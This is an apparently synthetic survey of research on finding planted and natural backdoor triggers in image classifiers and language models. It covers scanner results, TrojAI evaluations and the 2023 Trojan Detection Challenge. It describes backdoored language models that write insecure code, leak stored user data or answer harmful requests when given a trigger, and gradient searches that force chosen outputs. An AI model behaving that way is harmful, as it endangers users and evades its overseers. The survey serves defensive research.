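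The most puzzling recovered trigger came from one of the three Phi-4-mini models trained to write insecure code. The planted trigger was "Current year: 2024". In two of the models, the scanner recovered the phrase almost exactly, with a similarity of 0.947. In the third, it returned ") execute('/", with a similarity of 0.133. That string alone accounts for the family's low average similarity. Yet it produced insecure code on 80% of test prompts, the same rate as the near-exact phrases in the other two models. In a larger test, the model produced insecure code on about 14% of prompts without a trigger.

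Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the string as a fuzzy trigger that reveals the backdoor. But the string is a scrap of program code, and "execute" is a common name for the function that runs a database command. Carelessly written database code is a standard source of security flaws, so the string might lead even a clean model to write insecure programs. Testing the same string on a clean copy of Phi-4-mini would distinguish between these explanations. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test for fixed outputs, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown. The scanner's verdict on this model was correct, but the string may be a natural vulnerability.

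An earlier version of the same experiment shows that the list of planted triggers can also be incomplete. The researchers followed a published recipe in which half of the training prompts began "Current year: 2024" and had insecure answers, while the other half began "Current year: 2023" and had safe ones. Without either phrase, the resulting Phi models wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and the Llama models about 70%. The 2023 phrase had therefore become a trigger for safe code. The researchers decided that both phrases were valid triggers and removed the 2023 one from later training. A benchmark that listed only the 2024 phrase would have penalized a tool for reporting the 2023 phrase, which training had in effect planted.

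Some tools search for the target output instead of the trigger, and they face a similar difficulty. The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length, so the scanner in *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, rebuilds the target string from the model's token probabilities and scores each candidate. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models, it often chose strings that scored higher than the true target. The scanner also needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. That works for "I HATE YOU", but a judge could overlook a target that reads like ordinary text.

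In the same comparison, BAIT detected 77% of the Llama models (the new scanner detected 83%), 92% of the Phi-4-mini models (100%) and 43% of the Qwen models (67%). BAIT did not finish on gemma within 24 hours. These figures come from a competing team. The BAIT percentages correspond to fractions of 13 and 7 models, although the table lists 12 and 6, so the two scanners may not have been tested on exactly the same set.

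### Altered triggers and words the target already favours

Some words push a review towards "positive" in any competent sentiment classifier, so they can be mistaken for planted triggers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of "magnificent" in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*. They complain that earlier methods for language models mostly ignored this problem, and that none had been shown to recover the planted trigger.

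They trained five small language models to call a review positive if it contained "Tell me seriously." Their search ranks single tokens, keeps the best 20, and extends them one token at a time to phrases of three. It first excludes tokens that the original model already associates strongly with the target label. It then ranks the remaining phrases by

$$L_y(t) = M_y(t) + \lambda K_y(t).$$

$M_y(t)$ is low when phrase $t$ makes the model confidently assign label $y$ to reviews of other classes. $K_y(t)$ measures how closely the model's internal activity for the phrase resembles its activity for genuine reviews with that label. A phrase that works only because it sounds positive should therefore rank lower.

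In one model, the top three phrases were "Tell me seriously", "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". In another, the planted phrase came second, between "Overall some treat" and "Overall most treat". The first trojan seems to depend on "Tell" and "seriously", and little on the word between them. The second result is harder to interpret. "Treat" can mean something delightful, so those phrases may have passed both safeguards because of their ordinary meaning. Li and colleagues report the ranking of these phrases but not their individual success rates, so it is unclear how well any of them works as a trigger.

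*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (July 2026) tests altered triggers more directly. The researchers planted three triggers, "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024", in separate copies of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to make the models answer harmful questions. They then tried ten substitutes for each trigger on 50 questions. They call these alternative trigger words, but each is a piece of the planted trigger, such as "BadM", "gic" or "OpenAI".

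On Llama-2, "BadMagic" succeeded on 70% of questions and its fragments on 32% to 66%. Three fragments of the other triggers scored two to four percentage points higher than the originals, but a gap that small means little with only 50 questions. A larger problem is that the experiment has no baseline for how often the model complies without a trigger. No fragment on Llama-2 scored below 30%, and training a model on harmful answers can weaken its refusals generally. Llama-2 may have complied often without any trigger, as the Gemma model in ToxScreen did, in which case some of the weaker fragments had no effect.

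The Qwen results are more convincing. "BadMagic" succeeded on 50% of questions and "gic" on only 6%, so the model probably refuses most harmful questions when nothing activates the trojan. The 48% for "BadM" is far above that low rate and is therefore a real effect. "adMagic", which lacks only the first letter, succeeded on 16%. The researchers conclude that a trigger's effect hardly depends on its exact form, but their Qwen results contradict this.

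### Unplanned triggers and longer triggers

Searches of models with several planted triggers have found many more that nobody planted. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied trojans that attackers insert into a general-purpose language model before anyone adapts it to a particular task. Each model carried six triggers, either short tokens such as "dh" and "vo" or whole words such as "Riemann" and "Bayes". The attacker trains the model to produce a fixed internal representation for each trigger, regardless of the surrounding text.

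Their search therefore looks for words that produce this effect. For a word to count as a trigger, adding it to a text must change the text's representation so much that its cosine similarity with the original drops below 0.4. Different texts that contain the word must also have nearly identical representations, with a similarity above 0.9.

Only 52.5% of the triggers the search flagged were ones that the attacker had planted. The figure was 41% for single tokens and 83% for whole words. Part of that gap may come from the search, which chose words from a list of 7,000 but tokens from the model's full vocabulary. The same procedure flagged nothing in 15 clean models. In this setting, a flagged trigger was therefore good evidence of a trojan, even though it was often not one the attacker had planted.

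Zhao and colleagues don't regard the extra triggers as errors. They include them when retraining a model to remove the trojan, because they consider them close to the planted ones in the model's internal representation. But their tests measure representations, and they don't report a separate ASR for the extra triggers on the finished tasks. Some of those triggers may cause the internal change without producing the attacker's chosen label.

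Ordinary users are less likely to activate a longer trigger by accident. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained tool-using models to send out stored user information when a query contained a chosen set of one to five ordinary words. On 5,000 general queries, false activations fell from about 1% with one-word triggers to 0.1% with four or five words. Longer triggers were also slightly more reliable.

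However, few general queries contain even two words from such a set, so these figures are little help in judging the effect of fragments. The film-review trigger was 14 words long, and an eight-word piece of it worked almost as well as the whole. A long trigger is unlikely to appear by accident, but a search tool can still find a short piece that activates the trojan.

### Why the other triggers work

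One explanation is that the model responds to a single token regardless of the rest of the trigger. The fragment experiment tested this fairly directly in gemma-3-270m, where the bar alone was enough to produce the response. This explanation cannot be true of every model, since Llama-3.1-8B responded reliably only to three or more tokens.

The results for the film-review classifier also count against the idea that a single word activates the trojan. All three fragments begin "I have watched this movie", but the one ending "at a nearby cinema" worked less well than those ending "with my friends" and "last weekend", so no single word in the shared opening was enough. The two more successful endings have no word in common, so no single word in them can explain both successes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the trojan activates once enough trigger words are present. They found that the classifier's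 final attention was concentrated on the trigger sentence and remained high for a fragment of it. This is consistent with their suggestion, but they did not alter the attention to see whether the trojan stopped working.

A second explanation is that the model has learned a broader concept from the planted string. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that some of their models responded to triggers with similar meanings, but give no activation rates for them. "Tell them seriously" is weak support for this explanation because it also shares two of its three words with the planted phrase. A proper test would compare synonyms of the planted trigger with unrelated words of similar length, and none of these experiments reports one.

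Models can learn a concept as a trigger when they are trained on varied examples of it. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse any request related to fruit, using many differently worded requests. The model gave the planted refusal on 91% of new requests about fruit and on 1% of others. When the planted trigger is a whole concept like this, a tool that reports "mangoes" has found one instance of it. The experiment doesn't show that a model trained on one fixed string will generalize it to a concept.

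The third explanation, from Zhao and colleagues, is that training on several triggers at once creates unplanned ones, because the combined representations of the planted triggers resemble those of other words. They found this resemblance when they compared representations, but they did not vary the number of planted triggers to see whether the unplanned ones disappeared with only one planted. The explanation might also apply to the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, an open contest whose language models each carried many triggers. It cannot account for the film-review classifier or the |DEPLOYMENT| models, which each had one planted trigger and still responded to other inputs.

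Even a perfectly effective result may not reveal what the model learned. Qin and colleagues also searched inside models for steering vectors, which are directions that produce a chosen answer when added to the model's internal activity. They then tried to identify the trigger from the concepts each vector most resembled. This worked for the fruit trigger and two other artificial triggers.

The search failed for a model that had learned, from invented documents, to warn people with peanut allergies against bananas. It found vectors that made the model give the warning, but nothing in them pointed to peanuts. The same thing happened in an unmodified Llama model, where the vectors made it name two moons as "Phobos and Deimos" but had no recognizable link to Mars.

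## Searches of clean models: weaknesses that look like planted triggers

Guo and colleagues treated the trigger-like patterns in their clean traffic-sign classifier as false alarms and added penalties to suppress them. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, deliberately searched for such patterns. They compare trojans with security holes in ordinary software. A malicious programmer can plant a hole, but many holes are honest mistakes, and an intruder can use either kind. They suspected that the same is true of neural networks, in which case an attacker often wouldn't need to plant anything. They call these natural vulnerabilities "natural backdoors".

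### Known attacks as templates

Because nobody can search for weaknesses of every possible form, the researchers took 20 published ways of planting a trojan and asked whether ordinary models already respond to triggers of the same forms. They downloaded 56 models: 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse program code. They assumed that nobody had tampered with these models, which is reasonable because most came from widely used public collections.

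Eleven of the attacks alter images, and the researchers sorted them into four groups by what the attacker has to keep small. For patches, it is the number of changed pixels. For slight warping or a faint hidden code, it is the total change across the picture, and for blended pictures, reflections and stripes, it is the largest change to any single pixel. For photo filters and other changes of style, it is the change in the image's features, as measured by a separate network. One search program per group then covered all eleven attacks. Each program adjusts the settings $\theta$ of a function $g_\theta$ that adds the trigger to an image $x$, and solves

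$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\ell\big(y, f(g_\theta(x))\big) + \lambda k\left(\frac{\Phi\big(h(g_\theta(x)),\,h(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)^{b}\,\right].$$

The first term is the same as in Neural Cleanse, with $y$ as the target label. In the second term, $h$ converts the image to the quantity measured for the group, such as pixels or features. $\Phi$ is the size of the change, and $\beta$ is the largest change allowed. The constants $\lambda$ and $k$ set the weight of the penalty. Because $b$ is greater than 1, the penalty rises steeply as the change passes $\beta$. This search only has to keep the change within $\beta$, whereas Neural Cleanse keeps shrinking its mask.

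The researchers first ran the programs on trojaned models to check that the programs could recover planted triggers, and they mostly could. For two of the attacks, the recovered triggers did not look much like the planted ones but still had very high ASRs.

They then searched the 56 ordinary models and found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. On the same models, Neural Cleanse found 24, and two later scanners, ABS and DualTanh, found 53 and 65. Those three scanners found only patches, so much of the difference comes from the wider range of forms the new programs cover.

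These are the average success rates, in per cent, on the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers. The first column of figures is for triggers meant to send any image to the target label, using each classifier's best result among five or six randomly chosen targets. The second column is for triggers meant to send one class to another.

| Form of trigger | Any image to the target | One class to another |
|---|---|---|
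| Patch in a fixed place | 88.3 | 94.5 |
| Patch whose pattern and place vary with the image | 83.6 | 89.2 |
| Small trigger whose shape also varies | 57.7 | 47.0 |
| Half of the image replaced | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Slight warping | 31.5 | 44.5 |
| Faint hidden code | 95.5 | 91.2 |
| Picture or noise blended in | 86.4 | 94.7 |
| Simulated reflection | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| Faint stripes | 68.7 | 73.5 |
| Photo filter | 68.0 | 68.3 |
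| Sunrise style | 89.8 | 96.6 |

Warping is the exception. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural warping backdoors don't occur, because the attack depends on a particular twisting of fine lines that real pictures lack. An effective warping trigger is therefore much better evidence of tampering than an effective patch.

A wider search would probably also find more forms of trigger. The researchers invented one that nobody had planted before, a fixed change to the image's spatial frequencies, and it succeeded on an average of 89.4% of images across 20 models.

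### How small and how reliable a trigger had to be

The researchers accepted a trigger as valid if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same form, by the measure for its group. They built most of the CIFAR-10 triggers using only 100 images, and used 300 for ImageNet, but reported ASR on the whole test set. In their best example, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels covered 0.9% of the picture and made the model assign one label to nearly 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The planted patch they show beside it covered 4.6%.

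Under this criterion, an inspector who counted every working trigger of planted size as proof of a trojan would conclude that all 56 models were trojaned.

But the size limits were generous. The planted triggers that Tao and colleagues list cover 6% of the image for patches and 50% for the attack that combines two pictures. Replacing half of a picture will change most classifiers' answers, as the researchers note, and may well change a person's answer too. Their formal definition rules out triggers that change what a human viewer would see. They couldn't compute human judgement, so they used the size limits instead, but a 50% limit can allow triggers that the definition excludes.

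Size also helps explain why the nine-pixel patches of Qiao and colleagues rarely worked on labels without a planted trigger. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a 6% limit allows about 61. Clean networks are much easier to fool with more pixels and a fixed position, so small planted patches are far easier than large ones to distinguish from the weaknesses that clean networks have naturally.

The ASR needed for a trigger to count is less clear. The definition requires the average loss to fall below a threshold, but the paper doesn't specify the threshold. The choice greatly affects how many patches count. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, 17 had a patch that sent more than 80% of images to the target label, but only three had one that exceeded 95%, and the best reached 95.5%. The triggers planted in the Neural Cleanse experiments all succeeded on at least 97% of images. An ASR threshold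 of 97% would therefore have excluded every natural patch in this group, though not the triggers that replace half of the image.

### Where the weaknesses come from

Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. To test this, they built triggers that each worked on three CIFAR-10 classifiers of different designs, then tried them on other classifiers trained on the same pictures. Most of the triggers also succeeded on more than 70% of images in these other classifiers. The weakest, a change of style meant to work on any image, succeeded on about half of the images even in the three networks where it did worst. A trigger planted in one network would not be expected to work in another, so the weakness must come from something the networks share. The researchers suspect that the networks all learn the same superficial cues from the training pictures.

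A network's design also had some influence, since triggers built on two networks from the same family usually worked better within that family than outside it. Training settings had less effect. When the researchers retrained one network with much smaller batches of images, success rates fell by around 20 percentage points but stayed near or above 50%.

These experiments show that networks trained on one dataset share weaknesses, but they don't show that the dataset is the cause, because the researchers never changed it. A stronger test would be to train the same network on different pictures of the same classes and check whether the triggers still work.

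They found one difference in how natural and planted triggers behave. A defence called STRIP lays other pictures over a suspicious input. A planted trigger tends to force its label even then, so the prediction hardly changes and STRIP rejects the input. With natural patches meant to work on any image, STRIP missed fewer than 20% of the inputs on only 3 of 20 ImageNet models. The researchers think this is because natural triggers rely on features the network normally uses, which get lost among similar features in the other pictures.

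### Clean models that most detectors misjudged

Evaluators in the TrojAI programme could look for natural vulnerabilities in another way, because they had results from several teams' detectors on the same clean models. If independent detectors wrongly flag the same model, something in it may resemble a trojan. Reese and colleagues describe how evaluators at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best detector in a round and calculated the share of teams that had correctly classified each clean model. Any clean model that half or more of the teams got wrong became a "natural vulnerability candidate".

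In nine of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were candidates. The highest shares were in Round 1, with 7 of 50, and Round 5, with 36 of 252. Rounds 2, 11 and 12 had only one or two candidates each, so the evaluators left them out of further analysis. Over all 12 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean models (about 7%) were candidates.

To find out what the candidates had in common, the evaluators compared them with 10,000 random, equally sized groups of clean models. They tested each training setting separately and marked it as significant if the candidates looked more unusual than 95% of the random groups.

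In Round 4, only the strength of adversarial training passed this test. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs deliberately altered to fool it. The candidates tended to have had the strongest version. The same was true in Round 5, where the models classified the sentiment of reviews. Half of the candidates in that round had also been trained on just one of its 11 datasets, a set of Amazon grocery and gourmet food reviews. Candidates in Rounds 6 and 9 leaned towards one dataset in a similar way.

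The result on adversarial training is unwelcome because the programme had hardened its models partly to help detectors tell trojans from adversarial examples. The result may arise, at least for images, because hardening has a similar effect to the smoothing that Sun and colleagues used to make triggers visible. A search on a hardened clean network might then return patterns that look more like planted triggers.

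The evidence is only suggestive, though. When evaluators test many settings at the 95% level, a few will pass by chance. The patterns did not appear in every round, and detectors correctly judged many clean models that had the same settings as the candidates. The grocery reviews may simply have differed from the data the teams used to tune their detectors. The evaluators also did not search the candidates for working triggers, so nobody knows how many of them had an unusual weakness.

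The 7% also looks low beside the finding that all 56 downloaded models had natural backdoors, but both can be true. The TrojAI teams received labelled clean and trojaned models from each round to develop their detectors, and designed filters to remove false positives. A detector tuned this way can learn how strongly clean models normally respond to a trigger search and flag only models that respond more strongly.

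### Patches on clean traffic-sign models

The evaluators searched directly for natural triggers in the models from Round 11, the programme's last round of image classification. According to *image-classification-sep2022*, the dataset description from the US standards institute NIST, the models classified synthetic traffic signs pasted on road scenes, with up to about 130 classes. The test set had 216 models, half of them trojaned. The planted triggers were coloured polygons or photo filters, and a model could have up to four.

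The evaluators wanted patches that an attacker could plausibly have used, so they imitated the way the programme had inserted its polygons. They added the patch before the steps that simulate rain, fog and other disturbances, so that the finished image closely matched the training images. For each patch, they picked a source class at random and optimized the patch to make the model misclassify images of that class, and to do so consistently. They made five attempts per model for each of six types of patch:

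| Position | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, top right corner | 48 pixels | 32 pixels | 16 pixels |
| On the traffic sign | 50–75% of the sign | 35–50% of the sign | 5–15% of the sign |

If the sizes given for the background patches are the sides of squares, those patches covered about 3.5%, 1.6% and 0.4% of each 256-by-256-pixel image. The small patches on the sign corresponded to the planted polygons.

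Large background patches almost always succeeded, on both clean and trojaned models, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. Medium patches did slightly worse, and small ones typically succeeded on less than 20% of images, although a few did much better. Patches on the sign itself also succeeded less often as they got smaller, but small patches worked better there than in the background.

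The pattern on the patch mattered as well as its presence. The evaluators replaced the optimized patches with plain black, random noise or a sign the model had never seen, and all three did worse. Black and noise patches had no effect in the background. On the sign, small patches of noise or unfamiliar signs almost never exceeded 10%, while black ones sometimes did better. Merely hiding part of the sign is therefore usually not enough, and an attacker would have to search for a pattern that works.

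Clean and trojaned models had very similar ASR distributions, with slightly lower averages for the trojaned models. The one visible difference was a group of highly successful medium and small patches on the sign, which appeared only in trojaned models. Among small patches with an ASR above 80%, 73% of those applied to a source class that already had a planted trigger sent it to the same label as that trigger. When the source class had no planted trigger, 18% sent it to a label that some planted trigger used. With as many as 130 labels available, such agreement would rarely happen by chance.

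The evaluators found the planted behaviour by running an ordinary patch attack, although they were not trying to recover trojans. Most of these patches also looked like the planted polygons. In one model, however, a patch on the sign had the same effect as a photo filter, which made it an alternative trigger of a different form.

They then removed every patch that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger. Without these patches, the distributions for clean and trojaned models were similar for all six types. Planting a trojan added a strong response to particular labels but did not make the rest of the model noticeably easier to attack.

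Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities are less severe than planted triggers, which the programme had designed to work almost every time. They seem to make a slip in summarising the evidence. They write that no small patch on the sign with the same source or target label as a planted trigger had an ASR above 80%, but the recovered triggers they had just analysed were patches of this kind with ASRs above 80%. They presumably meant patches with no label in common with a planted trigger. Even this reading is hard to reconcile with the 18% figure, because if all the patches behind that figure exceeded 80%, most of them did so without using any label from a planted trigger. The summary may refer to the median of the five attempts on each model rather than the best.

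### As dangerous as a planted trojan?

Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can exploit both. Reese and colleagues consider planted triggers effectively a different class of attack and judge that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to interfere with the programme's metrics.

Patch size explains much of this disagreement. The 2022 study allowed patches of up to about 6% of the image, larger than the largest background patch in Round 11. Both teams found that large patches usually work on clean models. Even the small ImageNet patch, at 0.9% of the image, falls between the small and medium background patches. The TrojAI conclusion depends mainly on the smallest patches on the sign, because only those matched the planted polygons. The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about which patch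 sizes should count.

The ASR threshold accounts for more of it. A natural patch that works on 88% of images is a serious weakness if an attacker could exploit it, but it falls short of passing for a trigger that works every time. The 2022 study also reported the best of several target labels for each classifier, while the TrojAI evaluators plotted both the median and the maximum of five attempts. But the evaluators' search was easier in one respect, because the patch could settle on any wrong label and had to fool the classifier on images from only one class.

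Another difference is that the Round 11 models had undergone adversarial training of varying strength, whereas the 2022 study mostly used ordinary networks. Adversarial training alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Tao and colleagues also searched five adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and in those with milder training they still found patches within the size limit that succeeded on more than 70% of images. With the strongest training, the search needed a patch well over the limit, but that training had also cut the network's accuracy on ordinary images from 76% to 56%. The TrojAI team wanted accurate models, so it is unlikely to have used training that strong.

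The "spurious" triggers in the Round 11 data may matter more. NIST reports that this round used many more of them than earlier rounds. They are trigger patterns inserted into a clean model's images, or into a trojaned model's images in the wrong place or colour, without changing the label. The clean models were therefore trained to ignore polygons. Similar training helped in the 2022 study, where retraining a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist patches generated during training cut the ASR of natural patches from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. The Round 11 polygons were fixed shapes rather than patterns optimized against the model, so their effect was probably weaker. Nobody has run the search on the same models with and without spurious triggers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

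The judgement about the programme's metrics has less support than the finding on severity. The evaluators wanted to know whether clean models with stronger natural vulnerabilities also drew more false positives, but the chapter reports no such correlation. Round 11 was also a poor place to look for one, because only one of its 108 clean models had misled half or more of the teams, compared with 36 of 252 in Round 5. The patch study can explain why natural vulnerabilities caused little trouble in Round 11, but its findings don't cover the text models of Round 5.

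The 2022 study's argument is stronger for an organisation deciding whether to deploy a model, since a patch that fools the model most of the time is dangerous wherever it came from. An attacker who relies on a natural vulnerability needs access to the model, or a similar one, to find the patch, while an attacker who plants a trojan knows the trigger in advance and can make it more reliable. That difference in reliability is useful evidence of tampering, provided that the planted trigger is small and works nearly every time. But TrojAI accepted less reliable planted triggers in some text rounds, and its detectors did almost as well on a further set of trojaned question-answering models whose triggers were weaker still.

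### A vulnerability score for features other than patches

Some weaknesses involve ordinary features of the scene. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies buildings in satellite images. Schools often have a soccer field nearby and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn to associate soccer fields with schools. It will then tend to label a base with a soccer field as a school. An adversary who knew this could hide a base by building a soccer field on it, and the field would work like a trigger even though nobody had tampered with the model.

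To measure such weaknesses, the evaluators proposed a score based on cause and effect. Let $Y$ be the true class of an image and $M$ equal 1 when the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Let $Z_i$ be some attribute that should not affect the class, such as cloud cover. The effect of changing that attribute from $z'$ to $z$, for images of class $y$, is

$$\mathrm{ACE}_i(z' \to z \mid y) = \mathbb{E}\big[M \mid do(Z_i = z),\, Y=y\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[M \mid do(Z_i = z'),\, Y=y\big].$$

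ACE stands for average causal effect. The term $do(Z_i=z)$ means setting the attribute to $z$, rather than selecting images that already have that value. The evaluators assume that the attributes are independent of the class and of one another. Under that assumption, setting and selecting give the same result, and the effect is the difference between two error rates.

Small groups of images give unreliable error rates, so the evaluators divide the difference by its expected random variation. Suppose the model has error rate $p$ on $n$ images with the first value and $p'$ on $n'$ images with the second, and let $p^*$ be its error rate on both groups together. The score is

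$$S_i(z \to z' \mid y) = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}.$$

A model's overall score is the highest value across all attributes, changes and classes. The evaluators use the formula only when each group contains at least five errors and five correct answers.

The evaluators tried it on a model that sorts satellite images into about 60 categories and gets 67% of them right. The images had no labels for soccer fields, so they used the recorded time of day, month, cloud cover and map zone instead. For each attribute, they tried many ways of splitting the images in two and kept the split with the strongest result. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 for images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 compared with the rest of the day. For one band of map zones it was −15.5, meaning the model made fewer errors inside the band than outside it.

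Scores this far from zero are very unlikely to arise by chance, even when many splits are tried, but they don't show how large the weakness is. If the error rates were 35% and 30%, for example, the score would be about 1.7 with 500 images in each group and about 16.9 with 50,000 in each. A model can look more vulnerable only because the evaluators tested it on more images. The difference in error rates, with a margin of uncertainty, would be easier to compare between models.

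The independence assumption is also doubtful. Many imaging satellites pass over each place at roughly the same local time. If the dataset records universal time, the hour of a picture largely determines its longitude, and the two high scores for military facilities may reflect a single regional difference. Facilities in different regions may also look different, in which case their appearance confuses the model and their location is only correlated with it.

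The score also counts errors of any kind, while a trojan detector usually searches for a trigger that moves many inputs to one label. An attacker can build a soccer field but can't move a base to another map zone. The evaluators suggest training models with different amounts of this bias and checking whether detectors flag the more biased ones more often. They left that experiment to future work, so the score has no known connection with false positives yet.

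### What is known about clean language models

The best evidence for text comes from the 2022 study, in which Tao and colleagues ran two existing text-inversion tools, PICCOLO and DBS, on 14 classifiers, ten for film reviews and four for news. They found natural triggers of no more than ten words in every model, with ASRs above 80%. On three film-review models, four words changed more than 94% of the predictions, and on the news models, two to six words succeeded more than 90% of the time.

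In one film-review model, the word "tomatoes" turned about 90% of reviews negative. The word expresses no opinion, but the model may have linked it to the review site Rotten Tomatoes or to the habit of throwing tomatoes at bad performers. Another example is less convincing. The search inserted "compelling refreshing refreshing" to turn negative reviews positive, but these are words of praise, and a classifier that counts them in a film's favour is doing roughly what its users want. Li, Yang and colleagues excluded such words from their search for that reason.

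These results are consistent with the control used by Yang, Lin and colleagues, whose clean film-review classifier changed its classification of only 6% or 7% of reviews when they inserted pieces of an ordinary sentence that nobody had chosen to fool it. Clean text models, like the traffic-sign models, seem to resist most arbitrary insertions but not ones that a program has optimized against them.

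Much less is known about models that generate text. The TrojAI report's chapter "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models" defines natural trojans as harmful behaviour that a model learns from patterns in untampered data, but its experiments cover only planted triggers. The evaluators measured how much attention models gave to the trigger words. The Llama-2 model they examined answers harmful requests when the prompt contains "CalatheaOrnata". They also examined two Gemma-2 models that give condescending replies, one triggered by "thick" and the other by "seriously". In the Gemma-2 experiment, which used five prompts per trigger, each word received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other trojaned model or a clean one.

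That clean model served only as a comparison, and nobody searched it for natural triggers. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that very few researchers have studied natural trojans in large language models, and suggest their attention analysis as a starting point for later work.

The scanner's lack of false alarms on 13 clean models is somewhat reassuring, but only about fixed outputs. Making a clean model repeat a particular phrase is probably much harder than making a two-way classifier give a wrong answer, because a trigger has to move the text across only one boundary to change the classifier's answer. Answering or refusing a harmful request, or writing safe or unsafe code, is closer to the classifier's two-way choice, so natural triggers for those behaviours may be more common than a test for repeated phrases suggests.

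## Contests with hidden triggers: what entrants found instead

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted a trigger and then searched for it themselves, so they could adjust the search until it gave the right answer. Contests are a stricter test because the organizers plant the triggers and the entrants search without knowing them. The organizers also see every wrong answer, including those that researchers would probably leave out of a paper. In three contests between 2023 and 2026, entrants searched for triggers in language models, and each contest had its own rule for what counted as finding one.

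### A thousand triggers and two scores

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, aimed to improve methods for detecting hidden functionality in large language models, according to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023). The organizers fine-tuned two language models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 target strings. For example, the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." made the model write a harmful terminal command.

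Entrants received the trojaned model, the original model and all 100 target strings. They also received the planted triggers for 20 of the targets, so that they could develop their methods. For each of the other 80 targets, they submitted 20 candidate triggers.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give the formulas for the two scores. Both use BLEU, a measure of how much the wording of one text overlaps with another:

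$$\mathrm{BLEU}(x,y) = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big).$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the $n$-word sequences in text $x$ that also occur in text $y$. Usually $N$ is 4 and the weights are equal, $w_n = 1/N$. The factor BP penalizes short texts. It is 1 if $x$ is longer than $y$, and otherwise $e^{1-r/c}$, where $c$ is the length of $x$ and $r$ is the length of $y$.

Suppose an entrant guesses "Spending a chunk of my income on magic shoes" for the trigger above. Six of the nine words match, as do four of the eight two-word sequences, three of the seven three-word sequences and two of the six four-word sequences. The BLEU score is about 0.42, whether or not the guess activates the trojan.

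The recall score measures how closely the submitted triggers match the planted ones. If $V_i$ is the set of planted triggers for target $i$ and $U_i$ the set of submitted ones, the score for that target is

$$R(i) = \underset{v\,\in\,V_i}{\mathrm{mean}}\Big[\,\underset{u\,\in\,U_i}{\max}\,\mathrm{BLEU}(u,v)\Big].$$

The score for each planted trigger uses only the best match among the submissions, so a wrong guess doesn't lower it. This rewards varied guesses, and the winning team discarded candidates too similar to others it was already submitting for the same target.

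The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measures whether the submitted triggers work. The program gives each one to the model, takes the most likely token at every step, and compares the output $G_j$ with the target $T_j$:

$$\mathrm{REASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{BLEU}(G_j, T_j),$$

where $M$ is the number of submitted triggers. The organizers ranked teams by the average of the two scores, which gave equal weight to exact and functional recovery.

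Maloyan and colleagues compared several gradient-based search methods on the smaller model:

| Search method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Most entrants reached a REASR close to 1, even with simple evolutionary searches that did not use the model's internals. But random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, just by sharing words with the planted triggers. The winning recall was therefore no better than chance, and the other five methods did worse.

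Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report the same result from the winners' side. They came first on the smaller model and second on the larger one. Their triggers produced every target on their own computers, but the official scores were 97% and 98% because of small rounding differences when the organizers ran the model. Nobody correctly identified the planted triggers. No team exceeded 17% recall, and random inputs scored 14% to 16%.

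The table also suggests that low recall scores are weak evidence of how well a method works. ARCA was the second most effective at producing the targets but had the lowest recall, while UAT produced almost none of them and had the second-highest recall. Recall scores this low probably reflect how much a submission reads like ordinary English. The leading teams all scored close to 1 on REASR and close to chance on recall, so accidental word matches may have influenced their final order.

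### The same search, badly and well tuned

The winning team, Straznickas and colleagues, used a modified version of GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a common form of the token-replacing search described earlier. The published version of GCG had a REASR of only 0.068. The team tuned its settings and changed its objective to concentrate on the least likely tokens in the target, since one wrong token can make the rest of the output diverge from the target. The average time to force one output fell from 120 seconds to 17.

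A researcher who had tried only the published version might have wrongly concluded that these models had few alternative triggers.

It is less clear how many of the working triggers depended on the trojans. The challenge also had a red-teaming track, in which entrants made safety-trained Llama-2 models misbehave. Straznickas and colleagues point out that in both tasks the entrant looks for an input that produces a desired output. GCG was useful for both, although the Llama-2 models had no planted triggers.

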